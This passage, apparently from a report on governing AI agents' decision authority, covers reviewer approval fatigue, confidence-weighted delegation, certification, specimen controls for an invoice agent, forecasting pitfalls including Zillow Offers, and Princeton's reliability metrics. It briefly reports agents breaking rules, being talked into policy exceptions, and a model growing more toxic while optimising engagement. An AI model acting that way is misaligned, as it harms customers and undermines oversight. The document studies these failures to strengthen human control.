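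The ban on critical overrides has the same weakness. A disastrous payment keeps the agent under supervision only if the clerk catches it, so careless review helps the agent qualify. Concurrence can also make a good system look bad, because reviewers sometimes override correct answers.

There is some evidence that reviewers scrutinize AI work less as they gain experience with it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

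Under IDC's test, the fall in requested changes would count as a sign that the agents were ready for more authority. The agents may have improved, since all four of the main ones received updates during the period and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. But approvals were much more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. An upgrade reaches new and experienced reviewers at about the same time, so better agents probably don't explain the whole rise in approvals. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which counts against a general loosening of standards.

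Software workers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described giving up on reviewing agents' logs and changes because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study concludes that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that someone wants the agent to decide alone. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability of asking people to confirm each action.

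Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If clerks start overriding an agent's decisions about one supplier, somebody should investigate, but if the overrides stop, the company still needs to find out whether the clerks are checking the decisions. Hsu and colleagues would check how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. They classify an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if the logs show that reviewers approve its proposals reflexively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Reviewers' agreement should count in an agent's favour only when they have passed a check like this.

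### How much weight to give the AI's confidence

An AI system may also say how sure it is, and it is tempting to hand over the cases it calls certain. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, separates three outputs that are easy to confuse: evidence about the situation, a recommended action and a stated confidence. For example, an investment system might put the chance of a downturn at 70%, recommend holding 20% of a fund in shares and report that it is 95% confident. In Dixon's policy the 95% earns the system no authority by itself. The policy sets the final action with this rule:

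final action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a process that the company has validated independently. The authority the company gives the AI is α, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the reference process recommends 60% in shares and α is 0.25, the fund holds 50%.

The company updates its beliefs about the market with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. It multiplies the earlier probability of each market state by the probability the AI gives that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If it previously put the chance of a downturn at 20% and the AI says 70%, the new figure is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%. (Before each update, Dixon also adjusts the earlier probabilities for how often markets change state.)

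The policy then calculates a risk measure called Belief-at-Risk:

BaR = H × (1 + D) × C

H measures how uncertain the company's beliefs are, from 0 to 1. D measures how far those beliefs have just moved, and C is the loss the company expects under them. At each step, the policy chooses the α that brings the most value now and later, after subtracting penalties for operational risk, α × BaR, departing from the reference recommendation, and intervening. A higher BaR therefore tends to reduce the AI's authority. In the example, if a downturn would cost $10 million and a calm market would cost nothing, BaR rises from about 1.4 to 3.8.

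If the company becomes certain that a downturn has arrived, H falls to zero and so does BaR, even though the expected loss is at its highest. The separate penalty for operational risk may still restrain the AI. Dixon says that other risk measures could replace BaR, and a company that used his policy should probably replace it.

He tested the policy in simulated markets with AI systems of different quality. The table gives average annual returns over 500 runs for each.

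| Simulated AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Compared with full reliance on the AI, the policy returned 2.8 percentage points less a year when the AI was perfect and 8.1 points more when the AI was fragile. Changing only the stated confidence did not affect the AI's authority, as the design guarantees. In a separate comparison, the policy beat five simpler rules in three of four scenarios on a score that Dixon calls governance utility. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score penalises much of what the policy is designed to avoid. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the policy's average rank only tied with that of a simple confidence threshold.

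A company that ignores an AI's stated confidence can still be misled by the AI's evidence. If the AI wrongly put the chance of a downturn at 99%, that estimate would shift the company's beliefs even if the AI sounded modest. So the company still has to compare the AI's past evidence with what happened.

The blending rule also suits some decisions better than others. If two recommendations differ on how much of an asset a fund should hold, the fund can hold any share between them. But in the jar dispute, if the agent recommends paying $48,000, the clerk recommends $40,000 and α is 0.25, the rule gives a payment of $42,000, which matches neither account of the deliveries. For such decisions, a company would instead have to vary which cases the agent handles or how much it may pay.

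### Independent checks and proof of benefit

A team that has spent a year building an agent may be too generous when it judges the results. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for certification by a body with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. The body would assess systems in use, publish comparable results and continue the assessments after release. Basic certification could rely on records that many companies already keep, while each higher tier would require stronger evidence that the system benefits the people it affects.

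In a comparison of ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, none required evidence that a system was producing any benefit. A company could therefore satisfy the main standards with a system that benefited no one.

A company can protect other people's interests without an outside certificate. For example, if an invoice agent might make small suppliers wait an extra three weeks for payment, the company can add a condition about waiting times.

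The arguments for certification are mainly analogies. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how service companies protect data, which spread because large customers began to require it. They concede that certification will have little effect if buyers continue to choose on price and convenience. The spread of SOC 2 is evidence that buyers can make a certificate common, but not that certified companies have fewer breaches. In June 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems, which may eventually provide better evidence.

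A certificate for a product can't cover the permissions and data that one company gives it. Hsu and colleagues address this with three levels of assurance for each deployed agent. At the first level the company describes the agent, at the second it tests the agent, and at the third a qualified outsider runs the same tests in the company's environment. Internal auditors may be independent enough for small invoice disputes. The case for an outsider is stronger in lending or hiring, where the people affected by errors cannot inspect the system.

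### Which conditions are necessary

| Proposal | What a company needs | What reduces or ends authority | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Six conditions, based largely on a record of use under human review | Not covered by the six conditions; IDC separately says people must be able to take back control at any time | No test reported |
| Pan and colleagues | A failure definition, an operating envelope and documented evidence | A material change in the system or its conditions | Worked examples, mainly from driverless cars |
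| Dixon | A validated reference process and a record of the AI's reliability | Rising Belief-at-Risk | Simulations and a replay of past markets |
| Papakonstantinou and colleagues | An independent assessor and, for higher tiers, proof of benefit | Continuing assessment after release | Analogies with other industries |

Three of IDC's conditions are necessary for almost any high-stakes decision. The company needs to have seen enough real cases to know the system's error rate. It needs a record of what the system did so that it can check that rate and trace failures. It also needs to limit the system's authority to the activity it tested, because its evidence doesn't cover other decisions. The company should add a definition of failure and a rule for when the evidence expires, because the error rate has no clear meaning without them.

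IDC's other conditions work less well as universal rules. High accuracy isn't always needed, since Dhar trusted trading algorithms that were right barely more than half the time. A better requirement is that the system's losses be acceptable compared with those of the company's existing staff. A ban on critical overrides could exclude a system that makes one grave error in 100,000 cases, even if clerks make ten. A rationale with every output may help reviewers, and the law may require one, but a company can tell from outcomes alone whether a fraud detector works.

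None of these sets is sufficient, and adding conditions protects a company only against failures that somebody has thought of. An agent could meet all six of IDC's conditions and still lose more than the company is worth, because none of them limits how much it can lose. A payment cap would limit the loss, but suppliers could still learn to exploit the agent after the test, and some objections to automation have nothing to do with performance.

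For this reason, a person should be allowed, but not obliged, to grant authority when the conditions are met. In the design proposed in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains autonomy on a skill only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, but loses it automatically when quality falls. The conditions should also become stricter as the authority grows. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level of autonomy, though it presents this as a design rule, not a proven result.

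### Specimen conditions for an invoice agent

This sample is for the food manufacturer's agent. The figures are illustrative and based on the costs and the clerks' error rate from the earlier example. The agent may pay a disputed amount but may never withhold one, so it can't wrongly refuse a payment and cause a supplier to stop deliveries.

The specimen sets the error limit at 0.5%, below the break-even rate of 0.625%, because each case the agent passes to a clerk costs $22 instead of $20 once monitoring is included. If the agent only just met this limit and passed 40% of cases to a clerk, the company would still save $5.20 per case on average.

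| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to pay the disputed part of an invoice from an existing supplier when the order came in a single delivery |
| Accountable person | The finance director, who signs and dates this page before the test begins |
| Permitted actions | Read the invoice, purchase order, delivery note and related emails; schedule a payment, which the company holds for 48 hours; pass the case to a clerk |
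| Prohibited actions | Withhold a payment, change bank details, decide on split deliveries or alter its own limits |
| Largest loss | $8,000 per case and $80,000 per day, enforced by the payment software and not by the agent's instructions |
| Failure | Any payment the company did not owe, or any prohibited action, even if the final amount is right |
| Correct answer | Two clerks decide each test case from the original documents without seeing the agent's answer, and the warehouse settles any disagreement |
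| Error limit | Wrong payments in no more than 0.5% of the cases the agent pays, with enough cases that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is also below 0.5% |
| Safety floor | No attempted prohibited action during the test |
| Cases passed to clerks | No more than 40% |
| Benefit to suppliers | The average time to settle a dispute does not rise, either overall or for small suppliers |
| Records | The company can reconstruct every case from its log, including the documents the agent read and the version of the agent |
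| What does not count | The vendor's benchmarks, the agent's stated confidence, and approvals by clerks who saw the agent's answer first |
| Who checks the result | An internal auditor who did not work on the project |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or immediately if anyone changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions |
| If the agent misses a condition | Clerks keep the decision; the team may repair the agent and test it again on new disputes, but may not relax a limit and reuse the old results |

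## Checking that a good prediction leads to a good decision

In the specimen conditions, an error is a payment the company did not owe, and two clerks with the original documents can usually tell whether one occurred. Many other business decisions rest on forecasts, such as which customers will leave or which borrowers will default. A company can lose money by acting on accurate forecasts. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways this happens, four of which matter to almost any company that acts on forecasts.

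### Ranking customers by risk or by effect

A phone company has a model that predicts each customer's chance of leaving within a year, and its predictions are exactly right. The company earns $500 from each customer who stays, and it can afford to send $50 credits to two customers.

| Customer | Chance of leaving without the credit | Chance of leaving with the credit | Expected gain from sending it |
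|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who is moving abroad | 90% | 88% | −$40 |
| Ben, who rarely uses the service | 70% | 75% | −$75 |
| Carla, who is looking at a rival's prices | 40% | 15% | +$75 |
| Dev, who is annoyed by a recent price rise | 20% | 5% | +$25 |

The expected gain from giving a customer the credit is $500 times the drop in their chance of leaving, minus the $50 credit. If the company ranks customers by their risk of leaving, it sends the credits to Ana and Ben and loses $115, but if it ranks them by how much the credit reduces that risk, it chooses Carla and Dev and gains $100. The risk forecasts are already perfect, so better ones wouldn't help. The company needs to know how the credit changes each customer's behaviour, and its ordinary records can't show that, because they record what each customer did either with a credit or without one, never both.

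The credit makes Ben more likely to leave because it reminds him that he is paying for something he doesn't use. Real campaigns have backfired too. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why retention plans don't work* describes an experiment by Eva Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher in which a phone company recommended cheaper plans to some of its customers. Within three months, 10% of the customers it contacted had left, compared with 6% of those it had not.

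### Outcomes the company never sees

A lender has to make a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. In a 2017 paper, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label. Wang and colleagues point out that Upstart, a lending company, has default data only on people who received loans. HireVue, which sells hiring software, trains its models on people employers had already hired.

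The missing outcomes can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose 300 people with little credit history applied to a lender last year. Loan officers approved 50 of them, all of whom had a reassuring letter from an employer, but nobody entered the letters in the database. Two of the 50 defaulted, so a model trained on these records will put the default rate for people with little credit history at 4%.

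This year the lender uses the model to approve 300 similar applicants. If the 250 without letters default 20% of the time, there will be 52 defaults in all, or 17%. Suppose the lender makes $2,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $10,000 on a default. It expected to earn $1,520 per loan on average, but it loses $80. Testing the model on old records would not have revealed the mistake, because those records also leave out everyone the officers rejected.

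A past decision can also improve the outcomes the company sees. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated hospital patients with asthma as less likely to be readmitted. These patients did better because hospitals were more likely to put them in intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld that care from the patients it was helping.

Selective labels can also keep a false belief from being corrected. If a lender wrongly thinks bakers are bad borrowers and refuses them all, it will never see a baker repay one of its loans.

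### Decisions that change the data

A clothes shop sells 100 jackets a week at $100 each, and each jacket costs it $60. The shop installs a model that forecasts demand and cuts the price to $80 every other week, when it predicts slow sales. Customers notice and start waiting for the cheap weeks. Soon the shop sells 60 jackets in a full-price week and 150 in a cheap one, and the model forecasts both numbers almost perfectly. The shop now sells 210 jackets a fortnight instead of 200, but its profit has fallen from $8,000 to $5,400.

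A decision can also make the forecast it was based on come true. If a lender charges a borrower more because a model rates him as high-risk, the higher payments make him more likely to default, and a default then counts as a correct prediction. Conversely, if a bank predicts fraud and the customer freezes her card in time, the prediction looks like a false alarm. Because measured accuracy can move in the opposite direction from the quality of decisions, a company that monitors a model for drift should track profits and losses as well as accuracy.

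Some people change their behaviour on purpose, like the suppliers who might file false disputes for $499. Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement, and borrowers open shop credit cards to raise their scores without becoming better at repaying. Thieves who find that a bank blocks foreign purchases can switch to domestic shops. A hiring screen can also leave an employer with even less data on the people it judges badly. Wang and colleagues give the example of a group whose members stop applying because they expect the screen to misjudge them.

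### Wrong targets and unknown payoffs

A model has to predict something that somebody has recorded, which may not be what the company wants. An employer that trains a hiring model on sales figures may end up hiring people who sell a lot by promising customers features that don't exist. Wang and colleagues distinguish the target (the recorded variable) from the construct (what the company cares about). Optum, a health services company, sold a tool called ImpactPro that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. People with poor access to care may cost little because nobody is treating them, so a model can predict their costs correctly and still miss how ill they are.

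Even with the right target, somebody has to decide what each outcome is worth. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) distinguishes prediction, which is estimating how likely each state of the world is, from what it calls judgment, which is working out the payoff of each action in each state. Its example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent.

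Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, F the bank's loss from approving a fraudulent payment, and R its loss from refusing a legitimate one. The bank should refuse the payment when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means when p is above R/(F + R). Suppose F is $400. If refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $10 in lost fees, it should refuse any payment with more than a 2.4% chance of fraud. If refusals also lead some customers to close their accounts, and R is actually $60, the threshold rises to 13%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 5% chance of fraud if R is $10 but approve it if R is $60, even though the prediction is the same.

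Agrawal and colleagues show in a simple mathematical model that prediction and judgment make each other more valuable, as long as judgment isn't too difficult. If the bank knows only that 1% of payments are fraudulent, it should approve everything whether R is $10 or $60, so it gains nothing by learning which value is correct. Once a predictive model can pick out the payments with a 5% risk, the bank needs to know R to decide whether to approve them.

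They also assume that only people can exercise judgment, which is less convincing now that a language model can read thousands of complaints and estimate how many customers leave after being refused. But the bank still has to decide whether to count its customers' losses in R as well as its own.

### What happened at Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes directly from their owners in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It renovated and resold them, aiming to buy a very large number and make a small profit on each. In November 2021 it announced that it was closing the service. The public record is more complicated than the common explanation that an algorithm led Zillow to pay too much for houses.

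In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for, and it predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter (Zillow, 2021). The segment that contained Zillow Offers lost $539 million before tax in the first nine months of the year and, according to Zillow's full-year results, $342 million in the last three, for a total of about $881 million. Zillow cut about 2,000 of its 8,000 jobs and sold its last 10,000 homes during 2022 (Zillow, 2023).

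When Zillow closed the service, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). On the same earnings call, Zillow (2021) said that its average result per home had swung from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Zillow also said that the business would need too much capital, as ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reported, and that sales had been delayed because it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes.

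It is less clear how far people overrode the pricing model. Investors sued Zillow, and *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises their complaint. They alleged that Zillow missed its buying targets, concluded that it was underestimating how fast prices were rising, and started a programme called Project Ketchup. Through this programme, it allegedly raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% in the summer of 2021, to well above what its algorithm and pricing analysts suggested. The same court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) gives 7% as the maximum increase, which doesn't fit an average of up to 8%. It also records the allegation that purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

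Some of these allegations came from former employees, and no trial tested them. Zillow denied fraud. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, and Zillow then agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, as Corso (2026) reported in *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*. But Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) confirms the adjustments and says they were meant to keep Zillow from offering sellers too little while prices were rising quickly. When the market slowed in the summer of 2021, the adjustments "began to overshoot the mark".

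By a rough calculation, the alleged increases could account for half of the write-down or more. Zillow's revenue per home sold in the third quarter was about $387,000, so an increase of 4% to 8% comes to $15,000 to $31,000. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. But this doesn't show that the model's unadjusted prices were right, since Zillow raised them because it thought they were too low. To work out how much of the loss came from the model and how much from the adjustments, an analyst would need the model's price, the human adjustment and the resale price for each house. Any company that lets staff adjust a model's output should record all three.

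Other common explanations have less support. Fortune (2021) stressed that estate agents understand their local markets, which suggests that Zillow needed more human knowledge. But a pricing expert already adjusted the computer's estimate in Zillow's usual process, although the company had begun to make initial offers without one in some markets. An economist quoted in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* blamed covid for the models' failure. The pandemic may explain why prices became hard to forecast, but it doesn't explain why Zillow bought three times as many homes as it sold during that time.

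The gaps between prediction and decision help explain Zillow's losses. Its best-known model, the Zestimate, estimated a home's current value, but Zillow's profit depended on the price several months later. Zillow used other models to account for the difference, and Barton said they weren't accurate enough.

House buying also has a selection problem. Two houses may look identical in the data when one is worth $290,000 and the other $310,000. A model that values both at $300,000 is right on average. But if the owners know what their houses are worth, only the owner of the $290,000 house will accept an offer of $300,000, and the buyer overpays by $10,000. This may have added to Zillow's losses, and the faster it tried to grow, the more of these sellers it would have attracted.

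### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues call a system predictive optimization if it uses machine learning to predict a person's future and makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. Lending and hiring models usually qualify, while a model that prices houses does not. Wang and colleagues argue that people should consider any such system illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

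Wang and colleagues argue that the public accepts these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They then list seven shortcomings that undermine those promises, including the gaps described above. Another is that social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. They also cite a mathematical result about fairness. If two groups default at different rates, a lender whose risk scores are equally well calibrated for both will wrongly flag good borrowers more often in one of them. Finally, a system that gave people a proper chance to contest its decisions would lose much of its efficiency. They argue that technical fixes won't remove these problems, and that new systems will probably have them too, because they come from the basic steps of building such a system.

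To test this, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight consequential ones for close study. They found at least partial evidence of all seven shortcomings in all eight. For Velogica, which assesses life insurance applicants, all the evidence was partial or circumstantial, which can mean that it came from a similar product or from their own analysis. They attribute some of the gaps in evidence to companies' secrecy. They also drew their list of shortcomings from past controversies. Their study is good evidence that the problems recur, but it doesn't measure how much harm the problems do or whether the systems' benefits outweigh it.

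One could reply that a company should compare the system with the people it would replace, as with the invoice clerks. Those people face the same four gaps. A loan officer who refuses every baker never learns that bakers repay, and a sales team can waste discounts on people who are moving abroad. People are also often worse at forecasting. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 2006 meta-analysis of 56 years of research, which found statistical predictions somewhat more accurate than those of mental health professionals.

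Supporters also argue that some decisions need only a forecast. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of carrying an umbrella, which has no effect on whether it rains. Wang and colleagues answer that few real problems are like this, and they found none in their analysis. That seems right for most decisions about people, since a loan or a job changes what the person does next. It is less convincing for other decisions, such as a shop ordering umbrellas because it expects rain, since the order doesn't affect the weather.

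The reply shows that flaws alone are not a reason to reject a system, since the alternative may have the same ones. But it doesn't show that any given system is better than the people it would replace. The 2006 meta-analysis compared predictions, but a company needs to compare the results of decisions. Staff aren't the only alternative to a system. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a formula using two pieces of information predicted reoffending nearly as accurately as COMPAS, a system American courts use that draws on 137. They also suggest choosing at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard when nobody can predict which will do best.

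A company can put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a system without calling such systems "illegitimate". Developers' own figures can be too high. The health software company Epic claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but a 2021 study measured 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues would ask for less justification when the stakes are low, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday advertisement, and they allow private firms more latitude than governments. The stakes are higher in lending and hiring, so whoever proposes a system there should have to show that it improves on both the current staff and a simple formula.

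### Tests for each gap, including for AI agents

All four gaps can affect an AI agent, even if it never outputs a probability. Selective labels affect it a little differently because a language model usually hasn't been trained on the company's past decisions. The missing outcomes mainly distort the company's assessment of the agent, but they can also distort the agent's decisions if the company trains it on old cases or puts them in its instructions.

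| Gap | How it can affect an AI agent | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't know the effect of acting | The agent gives refunds to the angriest customers, many of whom would have stayed anyway | Withhold the action in a random share of cases and compare the results, as in a randomised trial |
| The company sees outcomes only for some cases | The agent rejects warranty claims, and the company counts only successful appeals as errors | Approve or fully investigate a random sample of the cases it would reject |
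| Decisions change behaviour | Customers find out which phrases win a refund and tell each other | Keep a random group of customers or shops under the old rule, and look for unusual numbers of cases just inside a limit |
| The target is wrong | The agent closes support tickets without solving the problem, because the company scores it on tickets closed | Compare the target with a separate measure taken later, such as whether the customer had to call again |

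An agent can also change its own data within a single task, without retraining. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues showed this in a 2024 paper by having a language model write Twitter posts to increase engagement. The model was given the results of its earlier posts, and its later ones became more engaging but also more toxic.

A team can start checking the target before it builds anything. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) draws on social scientists' work on whether a measure captures what it is supposed to, and turns it into questions for a team to discuss when deciding whether to build a predictive tool.

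Tests on real cases cost money. In the lending example, each loan to someone without an employer's letter loses an average of $400. If the lender tried 50 of these loans first, it would lose about $20,000, compared with $100,000 if it approved all 250. It would probably see about ten defaults instead of the two the model predicts, which is a big enough difference to notice. The main drawback is that borrowers can take years to default. Until the results arrive, the lender should use the model only for the kinds of applicants whose repayments it has already seen.

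## Measuring reliability beyond accuracy

Even when a company measures the results of decisions, an error rate is only an average. A rate of 0.5% doesn't show whether an agent would treat the same invoice the same way tomorrow, whether a reworded email would change its answer, or whether its errors cost $20 or $20,000. Aircraft and nuclear engineers have long tested for these properties separately from average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, adapts the engineers' methods to AI agents.

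The study divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means that it still performs well when the wording, data formats or tools change. Predictability means that its stated confidence indicates when it will succeed. Safety, in the study's narrow sense, depends on how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

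### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Suppose the food manufacturer runs two agents many times on the same set of invoice disputes, and both are right 90% of the time. The steady agent fails on the same tenth of the disputes in every run, while the erratic agent fails on each dispute in one run out of ten.

Outcome consistency separates them:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

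Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. For the steady agent, p is always 0 or 1, so it scores 1 on every task and 1.0 overall. For the erratic agent, p is 0.9 on every task, so it scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.

The company can look for what the steady agent's failures have in common. If they all involve split deliveries, it can leave those disputes to the clerks and let the agent decide the rest, or ask the developer to fix that weakness. Dividing the work by type of dispute would not help with the erratic agent, because it fails equally often on every type. The erratic agent may also pay one supplier and refuse another with an identical claim, which the company would find hard to defend.

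If the erratic agent's errors are independent, the company can run it three times before any money moves and take the majority answer, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Rerunning the steady agent doesn't help, because it makes the same mistakes each time. The steady agent's error rate also depends more on the mix of cases. If split deliveries grow from a tenth of disputes to a third, its error rate rises to a third as well, while the erratic agent's stays at 10%. So consistency helps mainly when the company can tell in advance which cases the agent will get wrong.

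For repeated runs, researchers also use pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k, the chance that it succeeds every time. With five attempts, both figures are 90% for the steady agent. For the erratic agent, pass@5 is above 99.9% but pass^5 is 59%. Pass@k suits work that somebody can check and retry, such as writing software. Pass^k is more relevant to payment disputes, since similar ones arrive every week and each needs a correct answer.

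### The twelve metrics

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | A poor result for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | It pays a claim on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by type of action | Whether each run uses the same mix of actions | It checks the warehouse log in some runs but not others |
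| Consistency | Trajectory, by order | Whether each run takes its actions in the same order | It sometimes schedules the payment before checking the log |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs | One dispute costs 10 cents to process and an identical one costs $5 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail | It treats a timeout as proof that no delivery note exists |
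| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change | It misreads delivery dates after the warehouse changes their format |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy when someone rewords the request | It understands "short delivery" but not "missing cases" |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | It states 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time |
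| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures | It is as confident about wrong payments as about correct ones |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | It is very confident about many wrong payments |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | It often opens payroll files without permission |
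| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they happen | It rarely breaks a rule, but then it pays a stranger |

All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If an agent is right on 90% of disputes as the suppliers wrote them and on 72% after someone rewords them, its prompt robustness is 0.80.

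To measure calibration, a tester sorts the tasks into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

N is the number of tasks and n_b is the number in group b. The Brier score, in the version that Rabanser and colleagues use, is:

Brier score = 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²

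To measure discrimination, the tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the system had higher confidence in the success. Random confidence figures would score about 0.5.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated without showing which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose two agents are each right in 80% of cases. The first always states 80% confidence, so its calibration score is 1.0, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The second states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration score is only 0.90, but a company could use its confidence to decide which cases a clerk should review. The Brier score, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, reflects this difference: it is 0.84 for the first agent and 0.98 for the second.

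The safety score combines the frequency of violations with their severity:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the worst violation in those tasks)

A model's safety score depends on how often it breaks rules and how severe the violations are. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, broke a rule in 6.4% of customer-service tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its safety score was therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96.

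Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for poor safety.

The same reasoning applies to the safety score. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks or a low-severity one in 4%. The severity scale stops at "high", so a wrong $5,000 refund and a loss that bankrupts the company could count equally. A company should look at frequency and severity separately and read the worst cases individually.

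The overall score can hide other differences too. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it, so the steady and erratic agents' overall scores would differ by 0.04 if their other scores were equal. Hsu and colleagues take their list of reliability measures for banks' agents from the Princeton work but don't combine the measures into one score.

### How the Princeton group tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, agents do customer service tasks such as changing bookings and issuing refunds while talking to a simulated customer. An agent passes a task only if the database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors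 in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the other 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the group turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, so the remaining variation came from sources such as server load and rounding in the calculations. To test robustness, the group:

- had an AI model write five paraphrases of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments of ordinary messages;
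- made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, through timeouts, server errors and the like;
- changed the format of dates, times, field names and tool interfaces without changing their meaning.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate AI model, GPT-4o, checked the records for violations. On τ-bench, these included unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and policy exceptions that a customer had talked the agent into.

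The table compares GPT-5.5 with two earlier models on the τ-bench tasks, using Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
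| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Tasks with a violation | 64.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability, without safety | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

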